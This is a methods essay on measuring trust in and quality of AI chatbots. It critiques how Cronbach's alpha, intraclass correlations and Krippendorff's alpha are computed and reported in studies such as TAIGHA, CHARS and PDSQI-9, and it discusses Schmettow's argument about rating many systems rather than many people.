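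The team recruited 966 people in the United Kingdom and kept 752 after removing unsuitable respondents and those who failed attention checks. Alpha was 0.90, and the average correlation between items was 0.55. They ran an exploratory analysis on half the sample and a confirmatory one on the other half. In the exploratory analysis, the first eigenvalue was 5.15 (64% of the variance) and the second was 0.67, which is strong evidence for one dominant factor.

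In the confirmatory analysis, the CFI (0.96) and SRMR (0.03) were good, but the RMSEA (0.09) was not. The model has 17 degrees of freedom, while a plain one-factor model of eight items has 20, so the researchers apparently let three pairs of items correlate beyond what the common factor explains. They simulated 2,000 datasets in which their model was true and concluded that an RMSEA of 0.09 is to be expected by chance. But 95% of the simulated values lay between about 0.05 and 0.08, so 0.09 was unusually high even when the model was true. One factor is a reasonable approximation, but it doesn't explain everything the items share.

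A single factor has two plausible explanations. Trustworthiness may be a real general quality, since a company that works hard on accuracy may also take care over privacy and the law. Or users may form one impression of their chatbot and apply it to all eight questions. Alpha and the factor analysis would give much the same results either way. Yankouskaya and colleagues take it as a good sign that deleting any item would lower alpha, but that would also be true of an item that people answer entirely from their general liking of the chatbot.

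Several details suggest that the halo is substantial. Users can sometimes notice factual errors, but they cannot see how a company stores their data. Yet the items on accuracy and data security correlate at 0.66, more strongly than accuracy does with good performance across topics (0.61), which users can observe. The researchers describe accuracy, harmful content and clear explanations as the most closely associated items, but their table shows correlations of only 0.48 to 0.53 among them. The questionnaire also encourages a general answer by first asking respondents how far they trust their primary model and then beginning every item with "I trust".

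The total score also varies with things that have little to do with a model's conduct. How much the model helps people in their personal lives predicted the score more strongly than any other measure of competence, helpfulness or frequency of use. People who use both text and voice gave scores about 8 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 80, than those who use only text. Using voice does not itself make a model more law-abiding, but voice users may have chosen different products or may like AI more.

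Other evidence counts against a halo. The correlations range from 0.43 to 0.67, so respondents did not give the same answer to all eight questions. The average rating was also lower for data security (5.9) than for performance across topics (7.9), but different averages are compatible with a halo. Everyone may be a bit more suspicious about privacy, while those who like their chatbot best are still the least suspicious.

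The halo matters less if the aim is to measure users' opinions, as it is for PT-LLM-8, because a general impression is part of what the researchers want to know and may well influence whether people rely on a model. The halo matters a great deal if a company presents a high total score as evidence that its product protects data or obeys the law. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the total along with the separate items, but advise caution with the items because they share so much variance.

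To measure the halo more directly, researchers could tell half of the users of one chatbot about a leak of its data and ask all of them to fill in the scale. If users judge the qualities separately, the leak should lower the rating for privacy much more than the rating for clear explanations. If it lowers all eight ratings by similar amounts, they mostly reflect the halo.

### TAIGHA and evidence from outside the questionnaire

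Internal consistency is calculated only from answers to the scale itself, so developers need something else to compare the scores with. For example, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that measures how much laypeople trust and distrust a particular piece of health advice from an AI system.

GPT-4.1 wrote 60 items, and a program called AI-GENIE cut them to 28 by comparing their wording statistically, before anyone had answered them. Ten experts then rated the 28 for relevance and representativeness. The researchers removed the eight items that fell below the minimum I-CVI of 0.80. The other 20 had an S-CVI/Ave of 0.90, but only nine of them had the approval of all ten experts. To raise that proportion, the researchers also dropped the ten items that exactly eight experts had approved.

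This left five items on trust and five on distrust, with an S-CVI/Ave of 0.99. The first eight deletions show what the experts added, since the program had not flagged those items. Dropping the next ten is harder to justify, because most of the panel thought them relevant. Like deleting items to raise alpha, it improved a summary figure but risked narrowing the scale. Thirty laypeople then checked the remaining items for clear wording, and at least 28 approved each one.

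In the main study, 385 people in the United Kingdom each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms and decided whether the patient should seek emergency care, see a doctor or manage at home. They then read advice that another OpenAI model had written, decided again and filled in the scale. Alpha was 0.95 for all ten items together, 0.94 for the trust items and 0.93 for the distrust items.

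These high figures are due in large part to similar wording. The average correlation was 0.75 among the trust items and 0.73 among the distrust items. One trust item is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and another is about feeling comfortable following it. AI-GENIE has a step that removes items with very similar wording, but some similar items evidently remained. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge the scale's "limited construct breadth" and say they wanted a narrow measure.

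A two-factor model that separates trust from distrust fitted clearly better than a one-factor model, so the alpha of 0.95 for all ten items does not show that trust and distrust are one thing. The two-factor model had a CFI of 0.98 and an RMSEA of 0.07, which is within the researchers' limit of 0.08 but above the stricter limit of 0.06 that Larasati and colleagues used. The two factors correlate at −0.84, so they overlap heavily. The separation may be partly a product of wording, because all the trust items are positive and all the distrust items are negative, and respondents often treat positive and negative statements a little differently even when the subject is the same.

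The best outside evidence is whether people followed the AI's advice. For 146 participants, the AI's recommendation differed from their first decision, so the researchers could see whether they switched to it. Trust scores correlated with switching at 0.35 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.49; the 2025 preprint gave 0.37), and distrust scores at −0.19. If the trust and distrust items correlate with each other in this subgroup as they do in the whole sample, the difference in strength between these correlations is unlikely to be due to chance. It is better evidence for separate scores than the factor analysis, because a difference in wording alone would not obviously make one set of answers correlate more strongly with behavior.

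A correlation of 0.35 means that trust scores account for about 12% of the variation in switching. This is modest, but alpha does not measure links to behavior. The scores also correlated only weakly with respondents' confidence in their own abilities (0.13 for trust) and with a questionnaire on how smoothly they read (0.19). A general habit of giving favorable answers would have made these correlations higher.

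Kopka and colleagues claim that their scale is more closely related to reliance than existing trust scales are. It clearly does better than a scale of general willingness to trust technology, which correlated with switching at only 0.07. Its advantage over the widely used Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which correlated at 0.24, is less certain. With 146 people and two overlapping scales, a gap of 0.11 could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.09).

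The order of the tasks also limits the evidence. Participants filled in the scale after their second decision, so some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice. The correlation shows that trust and reliance go together, but not that the scale predicts what people will do. To test that, researchers would have to collect the ratings after participants read the advice but before they made their second decision.

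The short version of the scale, TAIGHA-S, has two trust items and two distrust items. The two trust items have an alpha of 0.88, compared with 0.94 for the full five, but both sets correlate with switching at 0.35. This is expected because random error weakens a correlation in proportion to the square root of reliability, so a rise in reliability from 0.88 to 0.94 should strengthen a correlation of 0.35 by only about 0.01. A developer with room for three more items would probably learn more by asking about something the first two missed.

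## Whether the scale tells people apart or AI systems apart

Cronbach's alpha describes differences between the rows of a data table. In the study of TAIGHA, a scale of trust in AI health advice, each row was a person, so the alpha of 0.94 for the trust items shows how well they separate more trusting people from less trusting ones. If everyone rates the same chatbot, its quality shifts every row by the same amount and adds nothing to the variance. A high alpha then reflects only differences between lenient and strict people, and is no evidence that the scale can rank chatbots.

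### Two tables from the same ratings

A researcher comparing chatbots needs ratings of several and has to flatten them into one table before computing alpha. Suppose three people rate three chatbots on two items, "helpful" and "clear". Each cell below gives the two ratings in that order.

| Respondent | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y | Chatbot Z | Average over chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 4.00, 4.33 |
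| Middling | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 3.00, 3.33 |
| Strict | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2.00, 2.33 |
| Average over respondents | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | |

The right-hand column is a *person-by-item table*, with each person's ratings averaged over the chatbots. The averages for the two items rise and fall by the same amount from person to person, so alpha is 1.00. The bottom row is a transposed *system-by-item table*, with each chatbot's ratings averaged over the people. The averages are 4, 3 and 2 for "helpful" and 3, 4 and 3 for "clear". Their covariance is zero, so the same 18 ratings give an alpha of zero.

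These people can tell the chatbots apart even though alpha is zero, since they agree completely that X is the most helpful and Y the clearest. But the two items don't work as a single scale for comparing chatbots, because X and Y get the same total for different reasons. A low alpha from a system-by-item table can therefore mean that the systems hardly differ, or that they differ in several unrelated ways.

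### Schmettow's argument

Martin Schmettow, a researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, recalls in his online book *The Designometricon* (2026) that he came to this problem while reviewing a paper on new rating scales for the ergonomics of school chairs. The study had plenty of participants, but they all sat on the same chair.

He calls the mistake the *psychometric fallacy*. A preprint, *The Designometric Perspective and the Psychometric Fallacy* (2025), sets out the argument, and a chapter of the book, *The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies*, gives the calculations. "Design" here means whatever people rate, such as a website, a robot's face or a chatbot. The argument has four premises:

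1. Rating scales in design research exist to rank designs.
2. A study can show that a scale ranks designs only if it includes a large sample of designs.
3. Every rating involves a person, a design and an item, so the data form a three-way box.
4. The standard tools accept only a flat table, and their results describe its rows.

So developers should average the ratings over people, which leaves one row per design, and then use the usual tools. If they average over designs instead, alpha describes how well the scale separates people by, say, how critical they are of a web page's looks. Schmettow adds that the person-by-item table can't be good enough, because a developer could then validate a scale for ranking designs with a single design. The design-by-item table from such a study has only one row, so the variance between designs can't be computed.

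He considers the fallacy fatal when the developers collected ratings of one or very few designs. His example is the User Experience Questionnaire, which its developers evaluated in six studies of a single design each. The fallacy is repairable when they collected ratings of many designs but averaged them the wrong way. A scale for how eerie robot faces look lies in between. Its developers used 12 animated characters but analyzed the data by person, and redoing the analysis by character would leave only 12 rows for a factor analysis.

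Marketing researchers had made a similar complaint decades earlier. Finn and Kayandé (1997), in *Reliability assessment and optimization of marketing measurement*, objected that reliability research focused on scaling individual respondents and ignored other purposes of measurement. Finn and Kayande (2022), in *An Application of M-MORE*, used ratings of online retailers' websites to choose items for several objects of measurement.

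The second and fourth premises are hard to dispute. The first is too broad, because some scales are meant to measure people. The recommended table also has weaknesses that matter a good deal for AI systems.

### A simulation and eight older scales

Schmettow illustrates the worst case with a fictional "Coolness" scale and designs that barely differ, perhaps the home pages of premium law firms. The text describes 50 designs, 50 people and three items, but the code uses 20 designs, 20 people and four items. The standard deviation is 0.02 for differences between designs, 0.2 for differences in people's general tendency to find things cool, and 0.5 for the random noise in each answer.

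Alpha came out at 0.92 across people (95% interval 0.84 to 0.96) and at 0.07 across designs (−0.61 to 0.46). The figures are easy to check by hand. Every row of either table contains 20 × 4 = 80 answers, so the noise variance of 0.25 shrinks to 0.25/80 = 0.0031 in both. Only the variance of the rows differs:

expected alpha across people = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0031) = 0.93

expected alpha across designs = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0031) = 0.11

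Schmettow's simulation shows that a scale can have an excellent alpha across people and a useless one across designs. It can't show how often this happens, because he chose the size of the differences.

His real data came from earlier experiments in which people looked at pictures of web pages or robot faces for half a second or two seconds and answered one item after each picture. The experiments did not test AI chatbots, and nobody used the products shown. The table also gives the average number of answers in each cell of the design, calculated from his counts.

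| Scale | Answers per cell | Alpha across people | Alpha across designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Hedonic quality (identity) | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Hedonic quality (stimulation) | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Attractiveness | 3.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Usability | 14 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Hedonism | 14 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Beauty | 14 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Eeriness | 16 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

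All eight scales had a higher alpha across designs than across people, the reverse of the simulation. By the standardized formula, the average correlation among the four Beauty items was about 0.25 across people and 0.89 across web pages. The pages evidently ranged from ugly to handsome, and people largely agreed about which were which. Computing alpha only across people would have made the Beauty scale look poor, although it was very good at separating those pages.

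Schmettow concludes that practitioners who reported alpha by person had better scales than they said. This is true of these scales and pictures, but probably not of leading chatbots, which all write fluent, polite answers and may be more like the law firms' home pages.

The low values in the last column may also be due mostly to having few answers per cell, and have little to do with the items. The scales with the fewest answers per cell have some of the lowest alphas across designs. For Credibility, 25 people gave 500 answers, which the analysis spread over 76 designs and five items. If the answers had been spread randomly, about a quarter of the 380 cells would be empty, although the chapter describes the tables as completely filled. With 14 answers per cell, alpha across designs could have reached about 0.92 if all the disagreement between items was random noise. Some of it surely was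 not, so 0.92 is an upper estimate.

The choice of table also affects which items a developer keeps. Two items on hedonic quality were among the best across people and among the worst across designs. A developer who selects items by the person table would keep both and might drop others that separate products well. Schmettow suspects that this has made some published scales worse, but the chapter is unfinished and has only a placeholder for the calculation that would test that suspicion by removing the poorly performing items.

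The number of factors also depends on which table is analyzed. The two hedonic quality scales and the credibility scale should give three factors. The analysis suggested one across people and five across designs, though with 1.3 answers per cell the five may be partly noise. The closest case for a chatbot questionnaire is BUS-11. Its five factors held across 137 people but not across 22 chatbots in *Evaluating the Chatbot Usability Scale* (Braun, 2023).

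### When the person is the right row

Whether calculating alpha by person is a mistake depends on what the scale is for. TAIGHA measures an attitude, and its developers were comparing people, so a person-by-item table was the right choice. Schmettow accepts such uses, and gives the example of a scale for the trustworthiness of designs, which a researcher could use to find out which participants in a cybersecurity training are too trusting.

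Alpha computed across people doesn't show whether a scale's items would vary together across AI advisers, so it isn't enough to justify using the scale to choose between two advisers.

Some constructs describe the match between a person and a system, such as perceived value alignment, which Hegemann and colleagues' scale measures. Averaging ratings over people hides this match, because a chatbot that suits half its users and offends the other half gets the same middling score as one that everyone finds moderately aligned. The natural unit of analysis for such a scale is one person's rating of one system, and the researcher needs people who have each rated several systems to see how much of the variation comes from the match.

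PT-LLM-8, the trustworthiness scale, is harder to classify. Respondents rated whichever model they used most, so differences in scores can come from the person or the model, and alpha does not separate the two. Averaging the answers for each model would not separate them either, because people chose their own model, and a model with unusually enthusiastic users would look more trustworthy than it is.

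### More raters raise alpha across systems

Alpha across systems depends on how many people stand behind each average. In the Coolness simulation, the expected alpha across designs changes as follows if everyone rates all 20 designs on the same four items:

| People | Expected alpha across designs |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 0.72 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 |

With the same items and designs, adding raters reduces the noise in each design's average, until even very small differences between designs stand out. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general formula, from generalizability theory, which divides each source of error by the number of items, the number of raters or both.

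In Schmettow's simulation, the Coolness scale couldn't rank law firms' home pages with 20 people. The contrast between 0.92 and 0.07 would have disappeared with 2,000 people, so the simulation doesn't show that the items themselves can't rank the pages.

An ordinary buyer, such as a hospital that asks ten physicians to rate two products, can't rely on an alpha that a developer obtained by averaging 400 people's ratings. Developers should publish the number of raters per system next to alpha, and preferably also the alpha to expect with five or ten raters. They should also report how many scale points separated the systems, because with enough raters, alpha can be excellent even when the difference is too small for any user to notice.

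### Too few systems to compare

Schmettow argues that validating a scale for rating designs takes about as many designs as validating a psychological test takes people. Developers of a scale for websites can find that many, but developers of a scale for AI tools that summarize hospital notes may find only a few on the market.

Alpha across so few systems is nearly meaningless. With two chatbots, any two items on which their scores differ correlate at exactly 1 or −1, because two points always lie on a straight line. If one chatbot scores higher on every item, standardized alpha is 1.00, however bad the items are. Even with 20 designs, the interval in the simulation was more than one point wide.

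A developer can enlarge the sample with older versions of a model or the same model with different instructions, but this changes how alpha should be interpreted. Adding obviously bad systems increases the differences between rows and raises alpha, much as the deliberate errors made the PDSQI-9 summaries easier to separate. If buyers will choose among good products, the sample should contain mostly good products, even though this lowers alpha.

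When a kind of product is new, Schmettow suggests building up the sample of systems over successive studies, as he and others did for the chatbot usability scale when chatbots were still scarce. The early systems may be obsolete by the time the sample is large enough, so at least one study should include both the newest systems and older ones for the same people to rate.

### Letting each person rate only some of the systems

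Spending ten minutes with each of 36 chatbots takes one person six hours. To shorten this, researchers can use a *planned incomplete design*, in which each person rates only some of the systems and the researcher decides in advance who gets which. In Schmettow's example, each participant rates a different set of ten out of 100 designs. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues, in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, collected 1,292 questionnaires from 209 people on 26 chatbots, or about six chatbots per person and 50 people per chatbot.

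Schmettow asks for at least one participant per design, which is enough to fill the system-by-item table after averaging over people. But if only one person rated a system, its row is that person's opinion, and the scores may be high because the system is good or because the person is lenient.

When everyone rates every system, leniency cancels out, because a lenient person raises all the averages equally. But when people rate different systems, a chatbot that happens to get lenient raters scores higher on every item. Alpha doesn't separate this effect from a real difference between chatbots.

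The effect is largest when each person rates only one system. Suppose 36 chatbots are exactly equally good, and a separate group of 27 people rates each of them. Averaging over 27 people divides both the variance from leniency and the variance from random noise by 27, so their ratio stays the same. The expected alpha from the system-by-item table therefore equals the alpha across individual people. If that is 0.90, the system-by-item table will also give about 0.90, even though the chatbots are equally good.

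This is a serious gap in Schmettow's method, because a developer could average the box of ratings in the recommended direction and still get an excellent alpha for a scale that measures only how lenient raters are. Alpha also wouldn't show whether different raters would have ranked the chatbots differently.

The remedy is to have each person rate several systems. The researcher can then subtract each person's average from their ratings, which removes most of the differences in leniency between people if everyone rates a similar mix of good and bad systems. A multilevel model, which Schmettow recommends for more advanced work, estimates the effects of people, systems and items together and works better when the mixes are uneven. A simpler check is to split the respondents at random into two groups, average each system's scores within each group, and see whether the two groups rank the systems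 similarly.

### Which table did CHARS use?

*Chatbot Rating Scale (CHARS)* describes a scale for the quality of health and social care chatbots, and its validation study covers an unusually large number of systems. Domain experts, information technology experts, graduate students and end users took part in a Delphi process that produced 25 items. The developers tried ten chatbots in a pilot, and then 979 people, including health professionals and researchers, rated 36 health and mental health chatbots on a five-point scale.

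The analysis supported three factors, which the developers named design, interactive user experience and functionality, with alphas of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.90. The abstract doesn't specify whether these alphas were calculated across the 979 people, the completed questionnaires or the 36 chatbots.

The developers probably used one row of data per person or per questionnaire, not one per chatbot. A confirmatory model with 25 items and three factors has at least 53 unknown quantities (25 loadings, 25 error variances and three correlations between factors), and 36 rows, one per chatbot, would hardly be enough to estimate them. With one row per person or questionnaire, the alphas reflect both differences between people and differences between chatbots, in unknown proportions.

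The study also reports intraclass correlations of 0.88 to 0.98, which would be more relevant than alpha if the developers treated the chatbots as the targets and the users as the raters. The intraclass correlation for interactive user experience is 0.98, well above its alpha of 0.88, which suggests that the two were calculated from different tables of data.

In Schmettow's terms, any fallacy here is repairable, because the developers have ratings of 36 chatbots. If each person rated only one, each chatbot had about 27 raters, and a high alpha across chatbots could still come partly from raters' leniency. If each person had rated six, each chatbot would have had about 163 raters, and the developers could remove the leniency before computing anything. They could settle the question by publishing the number of chatbots each person rated and the 36 chatbots' average scores on the 25 items.

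## Agreement between raters, and alpha computed over raters

The formula for Cronbach's alpha works on any table of numbers, so the columns can be raters instead of questionnaire items. Alpha then shows how consistently the raters order the targets. Studies of AI systems compute alpha both over items and over raters, and sometimes call both results "internal consistency".

### Raters in the columns

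In the worked example of alpha, five respondents rated one chatbot on three items. Here the rows are five AI-written answers and the columns are three physicians, each of whom scores every answer once for accuracy.

| Answer | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
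| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

The numbers are the same, so alpha is still 0.90. It now means that the physicians put the answers in much the same order, and that another three physicians like them would probably produce similar averages. It provides no evidence about whether items belong together, because the form has only one item. The rows are now AI outputs, so this alpha describes how well the scores separate them.

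Alpha over raters is also one form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms and noted that the one they call ICC(3,k) is equivalent to Cronbach's alpha. They calculate it from an analysis of variance, which splits the spread of the scores into parts called mean squares:

- BMS, the mean square between targets, is the number of raters times the variance of the targets' averages. In the example it is 4.43.
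- JMS, the mean square between raters ("judges"), is the number of targets times the variance of the raters' averages. Here it is 0.27.
- EMS, the residual mean square, measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for the targets' averages and the raters' averages. Here it is 0.43.

ICC(3,k) = (BMS − EMS) / BMS = (4.43 − 0.43) / 4.43 = 0.90

### Six coefficients for one set of ratings

Suppose the second physician is stricter and gives every answer one point less, so that the second column reads 3, 3, 1, 2, 1. Alpha doesn't change, because subtracting a constant from a column leaves its variance and covariances alone. Yet the physicians no longer agree on how good the answers are. A *consistency* ICC, such as ICC(3,k), leaves out differences in strictness, and an *absolute agreement* ICC counts them as error. For one rater, with k raters and n targets, the formulas are:

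consistency: ICC(3,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS)

absolute agreement: ICC(2,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS + k × (JMS − EMS) / n)

The last term in the second formula grows as the raters' averages move apart. Shrout and Fleiss also give a form, ICC(1,1), for studies where a different set of raters scores each target, so the raters' strictness can't be separated from other error. Each form has a version for the average of all k raters.

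| Coefficient | Original scores | Stricter second physician |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, different raters for each target: ICC(1,1) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| One rater, absolute agreement: ICC(2,1) | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| One rater, consistency: ICC(3,1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average of three, different raters for each target: ICC(1,3) | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Average of three, absolute agreement: ICC(2,3) | 0.91 | 0.82 |
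| Average of three, consistency: ICC(3,3), or alpha | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The small differences in the first column of figures come from having only five answers. In the last column, the reported value could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.90, depending on the form the researchers chose. In Shrout and Fleiss's own example, four judges who differed greatly in strictness rated six targets, and the six coefficients ranged even more widely, from 0.17 to 0.91.

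Consistency is enough for ranking chatbots that the same physicians rated, because each physician's strictness affects every chatbot's score equally. Absolute agreement is the right choice if different physicians rate different chatbots, or if a hospital will accept only a product that averages at least 4. J. J. Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate form of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss replied that this is too sweeping, because strictness has no effect on a correlation when the same judges do all the rating.

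Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise researchers to calculate all three single-rater forms instead of choosing one. If the three values are nearly equal, there is no systematic bias between raters. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, as with the strict physician (0.75 against 0.61), there is systematic bias. This is good advice, and it also removes the temptation to pick the form with the highest value.

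Reporting only "ICC = 0.85" is also ambiguous because there is more than one set of ICC forms. Popular statistical programs use the ten forms that McGraw and Wong defined in 1996, and *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* shows that four of these have no counterpart among Shrout and Fleiss's six. A useful report gives the design, the number of raters, and whether the figure is for consistency or agreement.

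### One rater or the average of several

The choice between one rater and an average usually changes the figure more than the choice between consistency and agreement. The Spearman-Brown formula, which is the formula for standardized alpha with raters in place of items, links the two. It gives the reliability of one rater, r, from R, the reliability of the average of k raters:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

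Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the warmth of 15 people. The average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but the reliability of a single observer was below 0.30. The study did not report the second figure, yet it drew conclusions about single observers. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both figures when a study averages many raters but generalizes to individuals. This is usually the case with AI in hospitals, where a panel does the validation and one physician later checks the output.

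### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha shares little with Cronbach's alpha except the name. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. For scores on a numbered scale, disagreement can be the squared difference between two ratings. In the original table, the average squared difference is 0.80 between two physicians' scores for the same answer and 3.10 between any two of the 15 scores, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.80/3.10 = 0.74. With the strict physician, Krippendorff's alpha falls to 0.54, while Cronbach's alpha stays at 0.90.

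Krippendorff's alpha describes single ratings, so it is close to the single-rater ICCs for agreement (0.77 originally and about 0.6 with the strict physician). Averaging more raters does not raise it. It can also be used when some ratings are missing and, with a different measure of disagreement, for ranks or unordered categories. By the usual convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667.

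### The PDSQI-9 reliability study

The reliability study of PDSQI-9, the form for AI-written clinical summaries, was large for this field. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7b and Llama 3-8b wrote the summaries, including the deliberately flawed ones, from real health records in several specialties. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations. The abstract gives this number as 779 summaries, but several physicians rated the same ones, and *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, in which AI judges use the form, describes 200 unique patient summaries.

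The developers reported an overall ICC of 0.867, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879. They also reported all three statistics for the eight attributes with five-point scores, based on five of the raters. The fourth column below gives the reliability of a single rater, calculated from the ICC with the formula above.

| Attribute | ICC | Cronbach's alpha | One rater, from the ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
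|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.43 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.666 | 0.24 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |
| Overall | 0.867 | 0.879 | 0.57 | 0.575 |

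An ICC of 0.867 for the average of five physicians and an ICC of 0.575 for a single physician are consistent with the same ratings, and the last two columns of the table are close in every row. The first figure looks strong, while the second is below the conventional cutoff for discarding data. A hospital that repeats the study with five trained physicians per summary can expect an ICC of about 0.87, but it should expect about 0.57 if it assigns one physician to each summary.

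The physicians agreed most on citations and length, which are fairly easy to check. On accuracy and thoroughness, which matter most for a patient's safety, a single physician's score had a reliability of only about 0.43.

For seven of the eight attributes, Cronbach's alpha equals the ICC to three decimal places. Two different quantities would be unlikely to match that often, and a single attribute has no other items over which to compute alpha. These alphas must therefore be computed over raters, and the ICCs must be the consistency form for an average of five raters. Synthesized is the exception, perhaps because some raters left it blank. Consistency ICCs leave out differences in strictness among the physicians, but the single-rater values and Krippendorff's alphas are close enough to suggest that these differences were small, at least after the physicians' joint training.

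The intervals around the two coefficients cannot both be right. For Accurate, the ICC and Cronbach's alpha are both 0.791, but the 95% interval is 0.790 to 0.793 around the ICC and 0.724 to 0.845 around alpha. The wider interval is much more believable, and is about the width expected from 120 summaries each rated by five physicians. The interval around the overall ICC, 0.867 to 0.868, is also far too narrow for a study of this size.

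### Good summaries, bad summaries and factors

The deliberate errors probably raised the ICC. Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.57 with the deliberate errors included, and the true differences among summaries from competing good products have half the variance. If the physicians' rating errors stay the same, reliability falls to 0.40 for one rater and 0.77 for five. With a quarter of the variance, five raters reach only 0.62. Nobody knows how much narrower the range of current products is, so a buyer can't assume that 0.867 applies when choosing between them.

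Comparing the best summaries with the worst has the same weakness. The developers did not report how well average scores would rank models, and three models were too few for a useful estimate. Their ICC treats each summary as a target, so it shows that physicians can largely agree on which *summaries* are better.

The factor analysis found four factors, which the developers named organization, clarity, accuracy and utility. Together they explain 58% of the variance. With eight attributes, there are about two per factor, which is few, but the result is still evidence against adding all the attributes into one quality score.

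### Where the overall alpha of 0.879 comes from

The developers present the overall Cronbach's alpha as evidence of strong internal consistency. Their factor analysis makes this hard to believe. Its first eigenvalue was 2.648 for the eight attributes. The variance of a total score can never exceed the first eigenvalue times the sum of the item variances. Putting this limit into the formula for alpha gives:

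highest possible alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − 1/first eigenvalue) = 8/7 × (1 − 1/2.648) = 0.71

An alpha of 0.879 over eight items requires a first eigenvalue of at least 4.3. Some programs print eigenvalues after removing the variance unique to each item. If 2.648 is such an eigenvalue, alpha could be higher than an ordinary eigenvalue of 2.648 would allow, but still no more than 0.83.

The most likely explanation is that the overall alpha was also calculated over raters, like the alphas for the attributes. This is an inference, because the developers do not describe the data table they used to calculate it. They might instead have averaged the five physicians' scores before calculating alpha over items, but not before the factor analysis. Averaging reduces noise, which makes items correlate more strongly and could raise alpha above 0.71.

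With five raters and 120 summaries, the interval around the overall alpha should run from about 0.84 to 0.91, but the reported interval is narrower, from 0.867 to 0.891. It fits a table of about a thousand rows, eight times as many, which would result if every attribute of every summary had its own row. Eight items and 779 evaluations would give almost the same width, but the eigenvalue is evidence against that reading.

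If each attribute of a summary did get its own row, physicians could raise the coefficient just by agreeing that Comprehensible scores are higher than Cited scores, even if they couldn't tell any two summaries apart. Nearly all the summaries score high on Comprehensible. This could be one reason why the overall ICC is higher than the ICCs for six of the eight attributes.

The journal version of June 2025, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, reports the same alpha and interval and cites them as support for structural validity. If alpha was computed over raters, it repeats the evidence from the ICC and is not evidence about structure. The average correlation between attributes would then be at most about 0.24, not the 0.45 implied by an alpha of 0.879 over nine items.

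Low correlations between attributes are a reason to report the attributes one by one, not a defect in this form. A summary can be well organized and still cite the wrong note, and the checklist is useful because it covers separate faults.

### Alpha across ten anesthesiologists

Babun and Oluş (2026), in *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 30 patients' questions about sedation. Ten anesthesiologists, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5. The methods section names Cronbach's alpha as the measure of "internal consistency among the expert evaluators", which is alpha over raters, but the results section gives no value for it.

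Alpha was probably high, because the chatbots' average scores were so far apart. Gemini averaged 4.73, Copilot 4.01 and ChatGPT 2.89, while the scores of each chatbot's 30 answers had a standard deviation of only 0.16 to 0.26. The variance of all 90 answers' average scores was therefore about 0.62, but among answers from the same chatbot it was only about 0.04. If alpha was 0.95, the error variance of the panel's averages would be 5% of 0.62, or 0.031, and the reliability among answers from one chatbot would be only 1 − 0.031/0.041, or about 0.24. The panel could then rank the three chatbots with confidence but could hardly tell which of Gemini's answers was worst.

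Two other reviewers in the study rated the extent of unsupported statements in each answer from 0 to 3. They agreed on 96.7% of the answers, but their weighted kappa was only 0.67. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalizes larger disagreements more. In the final ratings, 84 of the 90 answers were "minor". Two reviewers who each chose that category so often would agree on about 87% of answers by chance, so three disagreements were enough to lower kappa considerably. The low spread of the Comprehensible scores in the PDSQI-9 study had the same effect.

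### Alpha across repeated answers

The columns can also be repeated answers by the same chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots as Sources of Implant Dentistry Information for the Public*, Binaljadm, Alqutaibi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Copilot 20 questions about dental implants on three occasions, a week apart. Two specialists scored every answer from 1 to 5 and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers computed alpha for each chatbot, with the three rounds as columns and the 20 questions as rows. The paper's main table lists these alpha values as ICCs.

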